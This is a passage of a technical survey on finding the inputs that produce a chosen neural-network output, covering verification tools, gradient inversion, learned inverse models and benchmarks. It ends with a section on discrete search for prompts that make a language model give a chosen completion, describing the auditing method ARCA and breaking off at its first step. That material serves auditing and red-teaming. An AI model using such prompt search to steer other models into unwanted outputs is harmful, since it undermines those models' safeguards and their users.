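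The repetition is necessary because a tighter range in one layer can help tighten the ranges both before and after it. In one of Kotha and colleagues' tests, repetition made the ranges of a hidden layer about 100 times narrower and the volume of the over-approximation about 10,000 times smaller. But the amount of computation grows with the square of the network's depth, whereas for ordinary forward bounding it grows in proportion to the depth.

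### Working back from a collision

*Backward reachability* is the problem of finding which states of a controlled system lead to a given later state, usually an unsafe one. In one of Kotha and colleagues' examples, a network controls an object's acceleration, and the state is the object's position and speed. Each step adds the speed plus half the acceleration to the position, and adds the acceleration to the speed. The unsafe region contains all states with a position between 4.5 and 5 and a speed between −0.25 and 0.25. Its preimage is the set of states from which the object enters that region in one step.

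When looking further back, looseness accumulates if each over-approximation becomes the target for the step before. Kotha and colleagues instead join several copies of the controller and the equations of motion into one deep network, and keep the original unsafe region as the target. Their over-approximations were up to 2,500 times tighter than those of earlier work on this system and took less than half the time to compute. For a quadrotor model with six state variables, they were 257 times tighter. These factors partly reflect how loose the earlier bounds were, and both systems are small.

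### PREMAP: proving that inputs do reach the target

INVPROP computes only over-approximations, so it cannot prove that any input reaches the target. Zhang and colleagues' tool PREMAP also computes under-approximations. It appends a layer to the network so that the target becomes one or more conditions of the form g(x) ≥ 0. An input must reach the target if the linear lower bound on every g is at least zero at that input, and cannot reach it if any linear upper bound is negative there.

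For the two-unit network, the lower bound on f is x1 + x2 − 1 − (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. It reaches 0.5 only if x1 + 3·x2 ≥ 4, which holds in the unit square only at (1, 1), so the first under-approximation is a single point.

PREMAP improves such results by splitting the input region and computing new linear bounds for each part. It can split on an input or on a unit:

| Split | Under-approximation | Over-approximation |
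|---|---|---|
| None | 0% of the preimage | 3.6 times the preimage |
| On whether h2 is on | Exact | 3.6 times the preimage |
| On whether h1 is on | 0% of the preimage | Exact |

Splitting on a unit helps because, in each part, the unit's exact formula replaces its two lines. By comparison, cutting the square at x1 = 0.5 gives an under-approximation that covers only 27% of the preimage. Splitting on inputs works well for networks with few inputs, but is impractical for images because they have too many.

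The table also shows that the best unit to split on depends on which approximation is needed. PREMAP chooses the region where the approximation and the preimage differ most in volume, then splits it on the unit that divides a sample of its points most evenly. It adjusts the values of α to make the under-approximation as large as possible, or the over-approximation as small as possible. The result is a union of non-overlapping, flat-sided regions. Stopping the tool at any time still leaves a valid approximation.

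Coverage is the volume of the approximation divided by the volume of the preimage. It is at most 1 for an under-approximation and at least 1 for an over-approximation. Exact volumes take a lot of computation, so PREMAP estimates them from random points. PREMAP therefore proves that an under-approximation lies inside the preimage, but only estimates how much of the preimage it covers.

### PREMAP2 and the reported run times

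*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) introduces PREMAP2, which chooses units mainly by how much error their relaxation causes. It also draws new random points when a region has too few left, and skips the slow calculation where, judging by the points, it would gain nothing. The new way of choosing units helped most. PREMAP2 also gives confidence intervals for its volumes. With 2,000 points, these were less than one percentage point wide for most tasks.

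The next table gives the under-approximations for five small networks trained on control tasks, with a ten-minute time limit. The goal was to cover 90% of the preimage in the first two tasks and 75% in the others.

| Task | PREMAP coverage | PREMAP time | PREMAP2 coverage | PREMAP2 time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 92% | 0.9 s | 100% | 0.2 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 91% | 3.9 s | 96% | 0.8 s |
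| Lunar lander | 49% | 600 s | 75% | 30 s |
| Cart-pole | 27% | 600 s | 78% | 21 s |
| Dubins rejoin | 0% | 600 s | 47% | 596 s |

Both tools had to split on units. Splitting on inputs might suit cart-pole and Dubins rejoin better, so PREMAP can probably do better on these two than the table shows.

Björklund and colleagues also tested the tools on 32 × 32 pixel pictures of traffic signs. A small patch of the picture could take any colours, and the task was to find which colourings still let the network recognise the sign. The patches ranged from 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels, so only 27 to 108 of the picture's 3,072 numbers could vary. One network had three layers of 300 units. The other was convolutional, meaning that it applies the same small filters across the whole picture, and had about 33,700 ReLU units.

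PREMAP2 reached 90% coverage within ten minutes in 85% of cases for the first network and 70% for the second, compared with 50% and 36% for PREMAP. ProbSpec, a tool that splits only on inputs, did so in 29% and 13%. In the cases where at least one tool had to split, PREMAP2 succeeded in 79% and 68%. Over-approximations were easier because most patches do not change the network's answer, so the set of all possible patches is often less than 10% larger than the preimage and meets the goal without any splitting.

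INVPROP and PREMAP2 can be compared directly on a two-input network that Kotha and colleagues trained to recognise unfamiliar inputs. INVPROP's over-approximation was 14% larger than the preimage and took 12 seconds with a graphics processor. PREMAP2's was within 10% of the preimage's size and took 2.9 seconds on an ordinary processor. PREMAP2 took another 6.9 seconds to find an under-approximation covering 90% of the preimage, and the network provably treats every input in it as familiar.

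### Why exact preimages are #P-hard

Describing the whole preimage is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT formula, because the preimage of the network built from the formula is exactly the set of satisfying assignments. An exact list of the preimage therefore gives the number of solutions, while a single witness shows only that one exists. In the example formula with four variables, each of the three clauses excludes a different two of the 16 assignments, so the preimage consists of 10 separate points.

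Counting can be hard even when finding a solution is easy. If every clause has only two variables, a fast algorithm can find a satisfying assignment, but counting the assignments is still #P-hard.

Estimating what share of the inputs lies in the preimage is much easier. With 10,000 random inputs, the typical error is at most half a percentage point, however large the network is. But the estimate gives only the preimage's size, not its location or shape, and it is of little use when only one input in a billion reaches the target.

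### Giving up proof for speed

Marzari and colleagues use sampling to find the location as well. Their method, RF-ProVe, gains speed by allowing a small chance of error. The user chooses the share c of the preimage to cover, the share ε of the returned region that may be wrong, and the probability δ that the result misses these goals.

RF-ProVe runs the network on random inputs and labels each by whether its output is in the target set. It then trains a collection of decision trees on these labelled inputs. Each tree repeatedly compares one input variable with a threshold, which divides the input space into boxes. RF-ProVe takes the boxes whose labelled inputs all have outputs in the target set, tests each box on n new random points, and keeps it if all n outputs are also in the set.

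If less than a fraction R of a box belongs to the preimage, the probability that n random points all fall in the preimage is below R^n. Setting this bound equal to δ gives the required number of points, n = ln δ / ln R, which is 459 for R = 0.99 and δ = 0.01. This number does not depend on the number of inputs or the size of the network. RF-ProVe only runs the network on chosen inputs, so in principle it also works on a black box.

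The user gives up certainty about every single input. Up to 1% of the inputs in a box that passes with R = 0.99 may still be wrong, which matters if one wrong input can cause an accident. The calculation also applies to one box at a time, so if 1,000 candidate boxes all fell short of R, up to ten would pass on average. Finally, RF-ProVe accepts a box without new tests if it already contains at least n of the original points, all with the wanted output. Those points are weaker evidence than n new ones because the trees used them to pick the box.

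These errors do little harm if another method makes the final check. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to mark the states from which a controller stays safe. Each marked state must be safe, and the next state under the controller must also be marked. A method like RF-ProVe finds regions where the network breaks these rules. The training program draws states from those regions, checks each one exactly and uses the violations to correct the network. Harmless states in the regions waste some samples, but a formal verifier can still find any missed violations at the end.

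Training was faster on all the benchmarks than with an earlier method that used gradient search to look for violations, and it usually produced larger safe regions. In tests with a small race car, a safety filter based on the network prevented every violation. However, the proof concerns a ReLU network that imitates the car's behaviour, so it applies to the real car only as far as the imitation is accurate.

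### Networks made of Bernstein polynomials

Another way to get tighter bounds is to change the network. In a Bernstein network, each unit applies a polynomial instead of ReLU. A few numbers, called *Bernstein coefficients*, describe the polynomial on an interval, and its values there always lie between the smallest and largest coefficients. For example, z² on [−1, 1] has the coefficients 1, −1 and 1, which give the bounds [−1, 1], while the true range is [0, 1]. On the half interval [0, 1], the coefficients are 0, 0 and 1, which give the exact range.

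*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) uses these bounds to compute an under-approximation and an over-approximation in the same run. It alternates between bounding the network forwards and contracting the ranges backwards from the target, then splits on the input or units that should reduce the error most. It can restrict many units at once, because a unit's computed range is usually much wider than the values it takes in practice. For each of p units, it separates a narrow central range from the rare values above and below it. This creates at most 2p + 1 parts, whereas using every combination of the three ranges would create 3^p.

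The largest network tested had 2.3 million parameters and classified traffic signs. All 3,072 numbers in a picture could change slightly, and each run took less than three minutes. For one group of networks, the under-approximations covered 43–65% of the preimage with 100 units per layer and 37–48% with 500. In a second group, the same increase in size reduced coverage from 16–70% to 2–14%. So for some of the larger networks, the method finishes but covers little of the preimage. An older method, adapted for comparison, had zero coverage in all 108 runs. The paper does not compare BernBRS with INVPROP or PREMAP, because both are designed for ReLU networks.

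The restriction to Bernstein networks is serious because few people use them. For any other model, one first has to train a Bernstein network as a surrogate. Albool and Shoukry did this for the last block of TinyBERT, a small language model used here to classify film reviews as positive or not. They let one word of each sentence vary, which meant varying 312 numbers. They proved that 6,320 of 6,321 replacement words leave the surrogate's classification unchanged. When they ran TinyBERT itself, its classification stayed the same for all 6,321. This agreement is encouraging, but it covers only those words and doesn't prove anything about TinyBERT.

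### How large a network the tools can handle

A tool can handle more units when checking a small box around one given input than when describing a preimage over the whole input space, because many more units stay on or stay off throughout a small box. Researchers compare tools for such checks at VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Kotha and colleagues report results for a 167,000-unit network from the 2023 competition, and also handled inputs of up to 8,112 numbers.

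To prove that no input in the box gets a wrong label, INVPROP assumes that one does and tightens the bounds accordingly. If the bounds contradict each other, no such input exists. Adding INVPROP to the verifier α,β-CROWN let it prove more properties. To limit the computation, the researchers applied the output condition only to the layers near the output.

The main obstacle to applying this to large language models, which have billions of parameters, is the looseness of the bounds rather than the time a single pass takes. Albool and Shoukry show that in a Bernstein network, the gap between the upper and lower linear bounds is exactly a sum with one term per unit. Each term is the distance between that unit's two lines multiplied by how strongly the linear bounds depend on the unit. More units generally mean a wider gap, and each additional unit that must be split can double the number of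 parts.

Transformers are harder to bound because attention multiplies computed values by one another, which requires relaxations for products and softmax as well as for single units. Björklund and colleagues list transformers among the architectures that PREMAP2 does not yet support. In the TinyBERT experiment, Albool and Shoukry replaced softmax with polynomials and examined one block with one free word. A prompt of 1,000 words, with word vectors of the same size, would have 312,000 free numbers, all passing through every block of the model.

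## Searching the input with gradients, and training a model to run backwards

Bounds on large networks are often too loose to be useful, but computing a gradient takes only a few times as long as running the network, whatever its size. Gradient search therefore works on much larger networks than interval methods or linear bounds do. It can find an input that produces the chosen output, but it can't prove that no such input exists.

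### The update rule and the Jacobian

Gradient inversion, which Williams used in 1986, keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input. Weber describes it as minimising a *discrepancy* δ, which measures how far the current output f(x) is from the wanted output y\*. Each step changes the input by the rule

x ← x − λ·∇δ(f(x), y\*),

where ∇δ is the gradient of the discrepancy with respect to the input, and λ is a small step size.

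This gradient depends on the *Jacobian* J, a table with one row per output and one column per input. Each entry is the rate at which that row's output changes with that column's input. If δ is half the squared distance to the target, its gradient is Jᵀ(f(x) − y\*), where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns exchanged.

A *Newton step* uses the Jacobian to choose the length of the step as well as its direction. It treats the network as linear near x and jumps to the nearest point where that linear function would reach y\*:

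x ← x − J⁺(f(x) − y\*).

Here J⁺ is the *pseudoinverse* of J, which gives the shortest step that produces the required change in output. For a network with one output, the step is the gradient of f multiplied by the required change in output and divided by the gradient's squared length.

In the two-unit network, suppose the goal is an output of 0.5 and the search starts at (0.9, 0.4), where h1 = 0.3, h2 = 0.5 and f = −0.2. Both units are on, so f = 2·x2 − 1 and its gradient is (0, 2). The output is 0.7 too low, so the Newton step adds 0.7 · (0, 2)/4 = (0, 0.35) and reaches (0.9, 0.75), where the output is exactly 0.5. An ordinary gradient step with λ = 0.1 raises x2 only to 0.54, and each further step closes 40% of the remaining gap.

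One Newton step is enough here because the same linear formula holds at both points. In a deep network, a step usually crosses into regions with other formulas, so the search has to recompute the Jacobian and repeat.

A step can also leave the set of allowed inputs. The Newton step from (0.1, 0.95) leads to (0.325, 1.175), which is outside the square. The usual remedy is to move each variable back to its nearest allowed value after every step. The search then follows the upper edge of the square towards (0.5, 1), which gives the output 0.5.

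### Flat regions and restarts

At (0.2, 0.3), both units are off. The output is 0 there and at every point nearby, so the gradient is zero. Neither kind of step moves the input, however large λ is.

Starts in the triangle where only h2 is on also fail, though less obviously. There f = x2 − x1 and the gradient is (−1, 1), so each step lowers x1 and raises x2 by the same amount. The output rises until x1 = x2, where h2 switches off and f is 0. Because x1 + x2 has not changed, h1 is still off, so the gradient is now zero. With small steps, every start in the half of the square where x1 + x2 is below 1 therefore fails. Starts in the other half succeed, provided the search keeps the input inside the square.

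The simplest remedy is to start again from another random point. If half the starts succeed, the chance that ten in a row fail is 1 in 1,024, whereas ten random draws without search all miss the target 37% of the time. The advantage grows for rarer outputs. For the target f ≥ 0.9, half the starts still succeed, but only 0.375% of random draws hit it.

Larger networks need many more restarts. In *Benchmarking Deep Inverse Models over time, and the Neural-Adjoint method*, Ren, Padilla and Malof (2020) ran gradient search on surrogates of physical systems and found that many starts either did not finish converging or got stuck at a poor solution. So they ran a thousand starts for each target and kept the ones with the smallest predicted error. On a graphics processor, a thousand parallel searches take about as long as one.

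Restarts help only if gradient search reaches the target from a reasonable share of starting points. For a backdoor that checks a digital signature, that share must be negligible if the cryptographic assumptions hold, because otherwise gradient search could forge signatures efficiently.

### Inverting digit classifiers forwards and backwards

*Inverting Neural Networks* (Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues, 2026) tested two inversion methods on MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel pictures of handwritten digits. The classifiers compute one score per digit, then use the softmax function to turn the ten scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total.

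Their forward method starts from a random image and looks for a root, i.e. a point where the difference between the actual and wanted outputs is zero. It uses the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm, whose step in its usual form is

x ← x − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + μI)⁻¹(f(x) − y\*),

where I is the identity matrix. When the number μ is close to zero, this is a Newton step, and when μ is large, it is a short gradient step. The algorithm raises μ after a step that makes the error worse and lowers it after one that helps. In the two-unit example, μ = 4 halves the Newton step from (0.9, 0.4), which then ends at (0.9, 0.575). At (0.2, 0.3) the Jacobian is zero, so no value of μ moves the input. Pattichis and colleagues allowed up to 30 steps per start.

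The backward method uses no gradients. It works on networks made of linear layers, invertible activation functions and a final softmax, and it undoes them one at a time:

1. Choose the ten probabilities and convert them into scores by taking logarithms and subtracting their average.
2. Undo the activation function of the last layer.
3. Subtract the layer's added constants and multiply by the pseudoinverse of its weight matrix W. This gives the shortest vector that the layer maps to the required values.
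4. Add a random vector from the *null space* of W, the set of changes to a layer's input that leave its output unchanged.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each earlier layer, then run the network on the resulting image to check it.

The forward method inverted two vision transformers, networks that cut a picture into small patches and process them as a sequence. The backward method inverted fully connected networks with SELU units, whose output always rises with their input.

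| Network | Method | Accuracy on real digits | Images found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 linear layer | Backward | 91.5% | Some resemblance to digits |
| 2 linear layers | Backward | 95.4% | Look random |
| 6 linear layers | Backward | 96.9% | Look random |
| ViT-tiny | Forward | 95.7% | Look random |
| DINOv3-Base | Forward | 99.8% | Look even more random |

All the images Pattichis and colleagues present received a probability of at least 0.9 for the wanted digit and at most 0.1 for every other digit, so they are witnesses confirmed on the networks themselves. The paper does not report what share of starts failed.

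### Why a confident classifier accepts noise

An MNIST picture has 784 pixels, but the classifier outputs only ten scores. If the first layer has ten units, its null space has at least 774 dimensions. Adding any noise in those directions changes the picture but not the output. Pictures that look like digits make up a tiny part of the preimage, so a method that picks solutions without regard to appearance almost always returns noise.

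The images from the one-layer network are a partial exception. For that network, the pseudoinverse gives a weighted sum of the ten rows of W. Each row contains the weights the network uses to recognise one digit, and often looks like a blurred template of that digit. With more layers, the pixels are connected less directly to the scores.

The forward method starts from noise and often needs to change it only slightly. Weber notes that the search can end at an image that looks almost the same as the random one it started from but gives the wanted output almost exactly. Many tiny changes to pixels can add up to a large change in a score. Suppose a classifier gives its two classes equal scores, and each pixel has a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1 in the difference between them. A probability of 0.9 for one class requires a difference of ln 9, or about 2.2. To reach it, each of the 784 pixels only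 has to change by 0.028 in the right direction, which is less than 3% of the range from black to white.

Training also does little to lower the network's confidence on noise. It rewards correct answers on pictures of digits, and softmax divides a total probability of 1 among the ten digits, with no option for "none of these". Suhail and colleagues report that early work on inversion found networks that recognised new digits well but failed to reject random patterns. To fix this, they retrain the classifier with an eleventh class that contains the images found by inversion.

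Pattichis and colleagues conclude that the images reveal vulnerabilities, and that images become more random as networks become more complex. They based the second conclusion on looking at a small number of pictures, and they inverted the transformers and the simpler networks by different methods. The results show that networks with high accuracy on real digits can still give confident answers on noise, but not that these networks misread real digits.

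### Does the backward method generate all solutions?

Pattichis and colleagues state that their backward method "generates all possible input images" for a given set of probabilities. This is true of a single linear layer by itself, but not of the whole classifier. For a single layer, if W·x + b = v has a solution, adding each vector in the null space of W to the pseudoinverse solution gives all the solutions.

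One reason is that softmax gives the same probabilities when the same number is added to all ten scores, so infinitely many sets of scores produce the same probabilities. The method uses only the set whose average is zero. For the one-layer network, if the ten rows of weights are linearly independent, the solutions fill a 775-dimensional region and the method samples only a 774-dimensional slice of it, so it misses almost all of them.

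The numerical safeguards exclude more solutions. The method sets very small singular values of W (factors by which the matrix stretches vectors) to zero to keep the calculation stable, so the inverse is only approximate. It also returns an error when a value grows too large. An attempt fails if the random vector from step 4 requires a hidden unit to output −2, for example, because SELU units never output less than about −1.76. The random vectors also have a limited spread, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the experiments, so the method almost never finds solutions far out in the null space.

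The method does not apply to ReLU networks, as the two-unit network shows. The inputs with f = 0.5 form two line segments, one from (0.5, 1) to (0.75, 0.75) and one from there to (1, 0.75). Working backwards from h1 − h2 = 0.5, the pseudoinverse gives h1 = 0.25 and h2 = −0.25, and the null space allows us to add the same number s to both. If s is greater than 0.25, both units are on, and undoing the first layer gives the input (0.5 + s, 0.75), which is on the horizontal segment. On the slanted segment h2 is off, so its weighted input could be any number up to zero, and we cannot recover a single value. Recovering this segment requires the inequality x1 ≤ x2. Pattichis and colleagues are working on an extension that handles such cases with linear programming.

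The backward method is therefore a good way to produce many different solutions, and the final check ensures that each one is correct. But if the method doesn't find a certain kind of image, that is not evidence that no such image exists.

### Keeping results near real data

People often want an input that could occur in practice, so they add a *prior*, a preference for some inputs over others. The simplest prior is a penalty added to the discrepancy. For images, Weber mentions *total variation*, which sums the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is high for noise and low for smooth pictures.

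Ren and colleagues use a penalty that is zero inside the range of the training data and grows outside it. Without it, the search often found false solutions outside that range, where their surrogates are unreliable. In a task of throwing an object at a target, the penalty reduced the mean squared error from 4.78 to 0.0000035. For a robot arm, the error was already tiny, and the penalty reduced it by about 40%.

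A penalty that is too strong keeps the search from reaching the target. For example, if the two-unit search from (0.9, 0.4) minimises half the squared output error plus half the squared distance from its starting point, it stops at x2 = 0.68, where the output is 0.36 instead of 0.5.

Another approach is to search only among the images that a *generator* can produce. The generator g turns a short list of random numbers z into an image, and the search adjusts z so that f(g(z)) reaches the target. If g learned from real photographs, its images usually look realistic, but the search then can't find unrealistic inputs that reach the target. Suppose that all real inputs to the two-unit network lie on the falling diagonal, so that g(z) = (z, 1 − z). Then f is never above 0 on the generator's outputs, and the search finds nothing, although 9.4% of the square reaches the target. This result is correct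 for someone who cares only about realistic inputs, but it misses other inputs that an attacker could send.

A generator makes realistic images only if something in its training pushes it to. Suhail and colleagues train theirs to satisfy a fixed classifier, so its images looked like nothing in the training data. The generator is *conditioned*, meaning that it receives the wanted label along with random numbers. If it is trained only to produce the right label, it tends to make nearly the same image every time, a failure called *mode collapse*. Suhail and colleagues therefore also penalise similarity between the classifier's features for different images. They encode the label as the position of the largest entry in a vector of random numbers, so that the generator has to explore more before it learns to decode the label.

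In a later version, the generator receives the label explicitly, and its training penalises any uncertainty in the classifier's output. *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits* (Suhail and Sethi, 2025) reports that the classifier labels generated images with near-perfect confidence even though they look unlike its training data. The paper tests this on four standard image collections, including house numbers and small colour photographs.

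The classifier can help make the generated images more realistic. In *Network Inversion of Convolutional Neural Nets*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) note that slight changes to a training image usually leave a classifier's answer fairly stable, while slight changes to a random-looking image leave it much less stable. They propose requiring that the classifier still give the wanted label when a generated image is changed slightly, which pushes the generator towards images that resemble the training data.

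### Learning the inverse directly, and why averages fail

Gradient search starts from scratch for each target output. If there are many targets, it may be quicker to train a second model that takes an output and returns an input. Its training data are easy to make by running the system on many inputs, recording the outputs and swapping the two.

The obvious way to train such a model is to minimise its squared error, but this fails when an output has several inputs. Take y = x² with x between −1 and 1. For y = 0.25, half of the training examples say x = 0.5 and the other half say x = −0.5. If the model answers c, its average squared error is

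½(c − 0.5)² + ½(c + 0.5)² = c² + 0.25,

which is smallest at c = 0. But 0² is 0, not 0.25. The model has learned exactly what its training asked for, the average of the correct answers, and the average is wrong. More data or a larger model will not help.

The average of several solutions is also a solution if the set of all solutions is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The preimage of f ≥ 0.5 in the two-unit network is convex, so the average of any of its points is also a witness. The preimage of f = 0.5 is not convex. For example, the average of the solutions (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.75) is (0.75, 0.875), where the output is 0.625, not 0.5.

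A *tandem model* avoids the problem by feeding the inverse model's answer into a fixed forward model and measuring the error between the resulting output and the wanted one. For y = 0.25, both 0.5 and −0.5 now have zero error, but 0 does not. Ren and colleagues point out that a tandem model returns only one solution per target, so running it again for the same target gives no new candidates.

### Models that return many solutions

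The alternative is to learn a probability distribution over inputs for each output and sample from it. The distribution depends on how often each input occurs in the training data, so a solution that is rare there will also be rare among the samples.

A *mixture density network* describes this distribution as a weighted sum of a few bell curves. Given y, it outputs the weight, centre and width of each. *Learning Generalizable Neural Operators for Inverse Problems* (2025) describes drawing a sample by picking a curve at random according to the weights, then drawing a point from it. For y = 0.25, a well-trained network has one narrow curve at 0.5 and one at −0.5, each with weight ½, and almost never returns 0. Someone has to choose the number of curves in advance, and the method is hard to use with many input variables.

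An *invertible network* learns the forward direction instead. *Analyzing Inverse Problems with Invertible Neural Networks* (Ardizzone, Kruse and colleagues, 2018) adds extra outputs z to store the information about x that y loses. For y = x², z has to record whether x was positive or negative. Together, y and z determine x. To find inputs for a given y, one draws random values of z and runs the network backwards.

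Its layers must be easy to invert. Each splits its input into two halves, u1 and u2, and computes

v1 = u1·exp(s2(u2)) + t2(u2)

v2 = u2·exp(s1(v1)) + t1(v1),

where s1, s2, t1 and t2 are ordinary small networks. Suppose s1 and s2 are zero, t2(u) = u² and t1(v) = v. The input (1, 2) then gives v1 = 1 + 4 = 5 and v2 = 2 + 5 = 7. To go back, compute u2 = 7 − 5 = 2 and then u1 = 5 − 4 = 1. This works although t2 has no inverse, because both directions only ever compute t2 forwards.

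Ardizzone and colleagues prove that the samples follow exactly the right distribution if two training errors reach zero. One is the error in predicting y, and the other measures how far z is from following a bell curve independent of y. In practice neither reaches zero. A
 second obstacle is geometric. A continuous invertible map cannot cut a connected set into separate pieces, as *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* (Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris, 2026) emphasises. The possible values of z form a connected line, but the solutions −0.5 and 0.5 are separate, so some values of z must give points in between, which are wrong. A good network makes these "bridges" very unlikely but cannot remove them.

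*Conditional diffusion models* start from random noise and turn it into a solution over many small steps, using a network that also receives y. The network learns to remove noise that was added to known inputs. *Unifying and extending Diffusion Models through PDEs for solving Inverse Problems* (2025) contrasts this with training a diffusion model on inputs alone. Such a model serves as a prior that can be reused for many inverse problems.

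*Conditional flow matching* is similar but has a simpler training rule. It draws a random point x₀ and a known solution x₁, picks a point on the straight line between them, and trains a network to predict the direction x₁ − x₀ from that point and y. To produce a solution, it starts at a new random point and repeatedly moves a little in the predicted direction. The network minimises a squared error, so it still averages, but over directions instead of final answers. For y = 0.25, a point slightly to the right of zero is more likely to be on its way to 0.5, so the average direction increasingly leads there. A point to the left ends at −0.5 for the same reason. Only points that start very close to zero may end up between the two solutions.

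### Benchmarks

*Benchmarking Invertible Architectures on Inverse Problems* (Kruse, Ardizzone and colleagues, 2021) compares ten models on two small tasks. One is to find the position and three joint angles that bring a robot arm's tip to a given point. The other is to find the starting position, angle and speed of a thrown object that lands at a given spot. It runs each model's answers through the true formula and measures the mean squared distance from the target.

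For the arm, an invertible network that receives y as an extra input to every layer had the lowest error, 0.008. A mixture density network came second with 0.012, but took about 600 milliseconds per target, compared with 11 for the invertible network. On the throwing task, an invertible network of the original kind had the lowest error, 0.019. A *conditional variational autoencoder*, which learns to compress each input into a random code and to rebuild it from the code and y, collapsed to an average trajectory there, with an error of 0.812.

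Ren and colleagues argue that an average over single answers is the wrong measure when you can test several candidates and keep the best. They allowed 200 candidates per target and added two tasks. One was to invert a wave-shaped function of two variables. The other was to design a material by choosing the radii and heights of four cylinders (eight numbers) so that its reflection spectrum matches 300 target values. The table gives the mean squared error of the best candidate, in millionths.

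| Method | Throwing | Robot arm | Wave | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search on a surrogate | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 67 |
| Invertible network with y as input | 1.2 | 0.88 | 27 | 445 |
| Mixture density network | 6.6 | 18 | 52 | 515 |
| Conditional variational autoencoder | 0.28 | 12,500 | 43 | 549 |
| Invertible network with y as output | 2,200 | 212 | 124 | 38,300 |
| Tandem model | 7,840 | 544 | 11,700 | 2,530 |

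Gradient search had the lowest error on every task but was also the slowest, taking 46 seconds for a thousand material designs when the other methods took half a second or less. The autoencoder that failed at the throwing task in Kruse and colleagues' tests came second on that task in Ren and colleagues' tests, but last on the robot arm. Ren and colleagues describe the success of training as somewhat random, so small differences between learned models in such tables mean little.

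*How well do generative models solve inverse problems?* (Krüger, Materne and colleagues, 2026) tests flow matching, which neither of these comparisons included, on the design of a gas turbine combustor. The models had to generate values for six design parameters, such as the diameter of a tube, that would achieve three given performance values. One of these, unmixedness, measures how unevenly fuel and air mix, with targets such as 0.02 or 0.1. The next table shows the mean absolute error in unmixedness by the number of training examples.

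| Method | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional flow matching | 0.0520 | 0.0118 | 0.0045 | 0.0029 |
| Invertible network | 0.0500 | 0.0258 | 0.0251 | 0.0200 |
| Conditional adversarial network | 0.0366 | 0.0244 | 0.0170 | 0.0174 |
| Bayesian sampling | 0.0716 | 0.0713 | 0.0715 | 0.0595 |

The adversarial network is a generator trained against a second network, which is trained to distinguish the generator's designs from real ones. Bayesian sampling moves randomly through the possible designs, favouring those whose predicted performance matches the target. Flow matching was the most accurate method for all three performance values at every training set size, except for unmixedness with 100 examples.

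Krüger and colleagues measured these errors with surrogate models rather than the real simulation, which takes about 96 core hours per design. They trained the surrogates on 1,000 simulated designs and also used them to create the benchmark's training data. The surrogate for unmixedness has an average error of 0.0131, more than four times the best error in the table. The benchmark therefore shows that flow matching inverts the surrogates well, but a design that meets its target according to the surrogates could still miss it noticeably in the simulation.

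Guilhoto and colleagues found that mixture density networks, which Krüger and colleagues did not test, do better than flow matching when data are scarce. One of Guilhoto and colleagues' tests was a true inverse problem: recovering x from noisy values of x/2 + 0.7·sin(5x), where several separate inputs can give the same output. The mixture network needed far fewer examples than flow matching, which caught up at 10,000 but still put too much probability on the regions between solutions. In another test, the models had to predict how a system develops when one of its settings is hidden. With 50 examples, the mixture network scored 86 and flow matching 691, where lower is better, and with 10,000 they were about equal. All of these problems have few variables and outcomes that a handful of bell curves describe well, which favours mixture networks.

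The best method depends on the amount of data, the number of variables and the time available per target. It also depends on how rare the wanted output is, because a learned inverse learns only from the outputs in its training data. Of 1,000 random inputs to the two-unit network, about four give an output of 0.9 or more. A model trained on those 1,000 pairs therefore has almost no examples of the outputs that are hardest to find by chance, whereas a gradient search on the network needs no such examples.

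## Searching over text: prompts that yield a given output

The searches in the previous section could change an input by small amounts, for instance by making one pixel slightly brighter. A prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so a search over prompts has to change at least one whole token at each step.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible 20-token prompts, so trying them all is infeasible even for short prompts. If prompts can be any length, then for some kinds of transformer it is undecidable whether any prompt yields a given output.

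### What the gradient is still good for

A language model first turns each token into a vector, its *embedding*. The gradient with respect to that vector shows which way it should move to make the wanted output more probable, but hardly any point in that direction is the embedding of a token. One can still use the gradient to estimate the effect of replacing the current token u with another token v:

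estimated gain = (e_v − e_u) · g,

where e_v and e_u are the two embeddings and g is the gradient. A single matrix multiplication gives this estimate for the whole vocabulary.

The estimate treats the model as linear, which is a poor assumption when embeddings are far apart. Suppose embeddings were single numbers and the score to maximise were z − z². At the current token, z = 0, the slope is 1, so the estimated gain is 1 for a token at z = 1 and 0.4 for a token at z = 0.4. The true gains are 0 and 0.24, so the estimate ranks the two tokens in the wrong order. Most methods therefore use the gradient only to shortlist candidates, then run the model on each and keep the best.

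### Any prompt, or the one that someone used

An auditor may want to know whether any prompt makes a model produce a certain output. Finding one such prompt is enough, and running the model on it confirms the answer. Someone who has an output and wants to know which prompt produced it needs one particular element of the preimage, the set of all prompts that yield that output. Running the model cannot confirm that a candidate is the original prompt, because every other prompt in the preimage passes the same test.

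The literature often mixes up recovering the original prompt with finding any prompt that yields the output. The full title of *PTP* (2026) includes the phrase "near-exact prompt reconstruction", but the paper's formal definition accepts any prompt whose replies are close enough to the observed one. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) warns that an input generated to match a model's outputs need not resemble the original input at all.

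### Changing one token at a time

In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) search for any prompt that produces a wanted behaviour. They use *greedy decoding*, where the model always picks the most probable next token, so each prompt has exactly one completion. The auditor supplies a score for the behaviour, such as 1 if the completion is a given name and 0 otherwise.

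This score is 0 almost everywhere, so it can't guide a search. The search therefore also maximises the probability of the wanted completion. Success is certain once that probability exceeds 0.5, because it is the product of the probabilities of the completion's tokens. Each of those must then also exceed 0.5, so no other token can be more probable. In practice, a much lower probability for the completion is often enough.

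Their algorithm, ARCA, works as follows:

1. Pick a position in the prompt.
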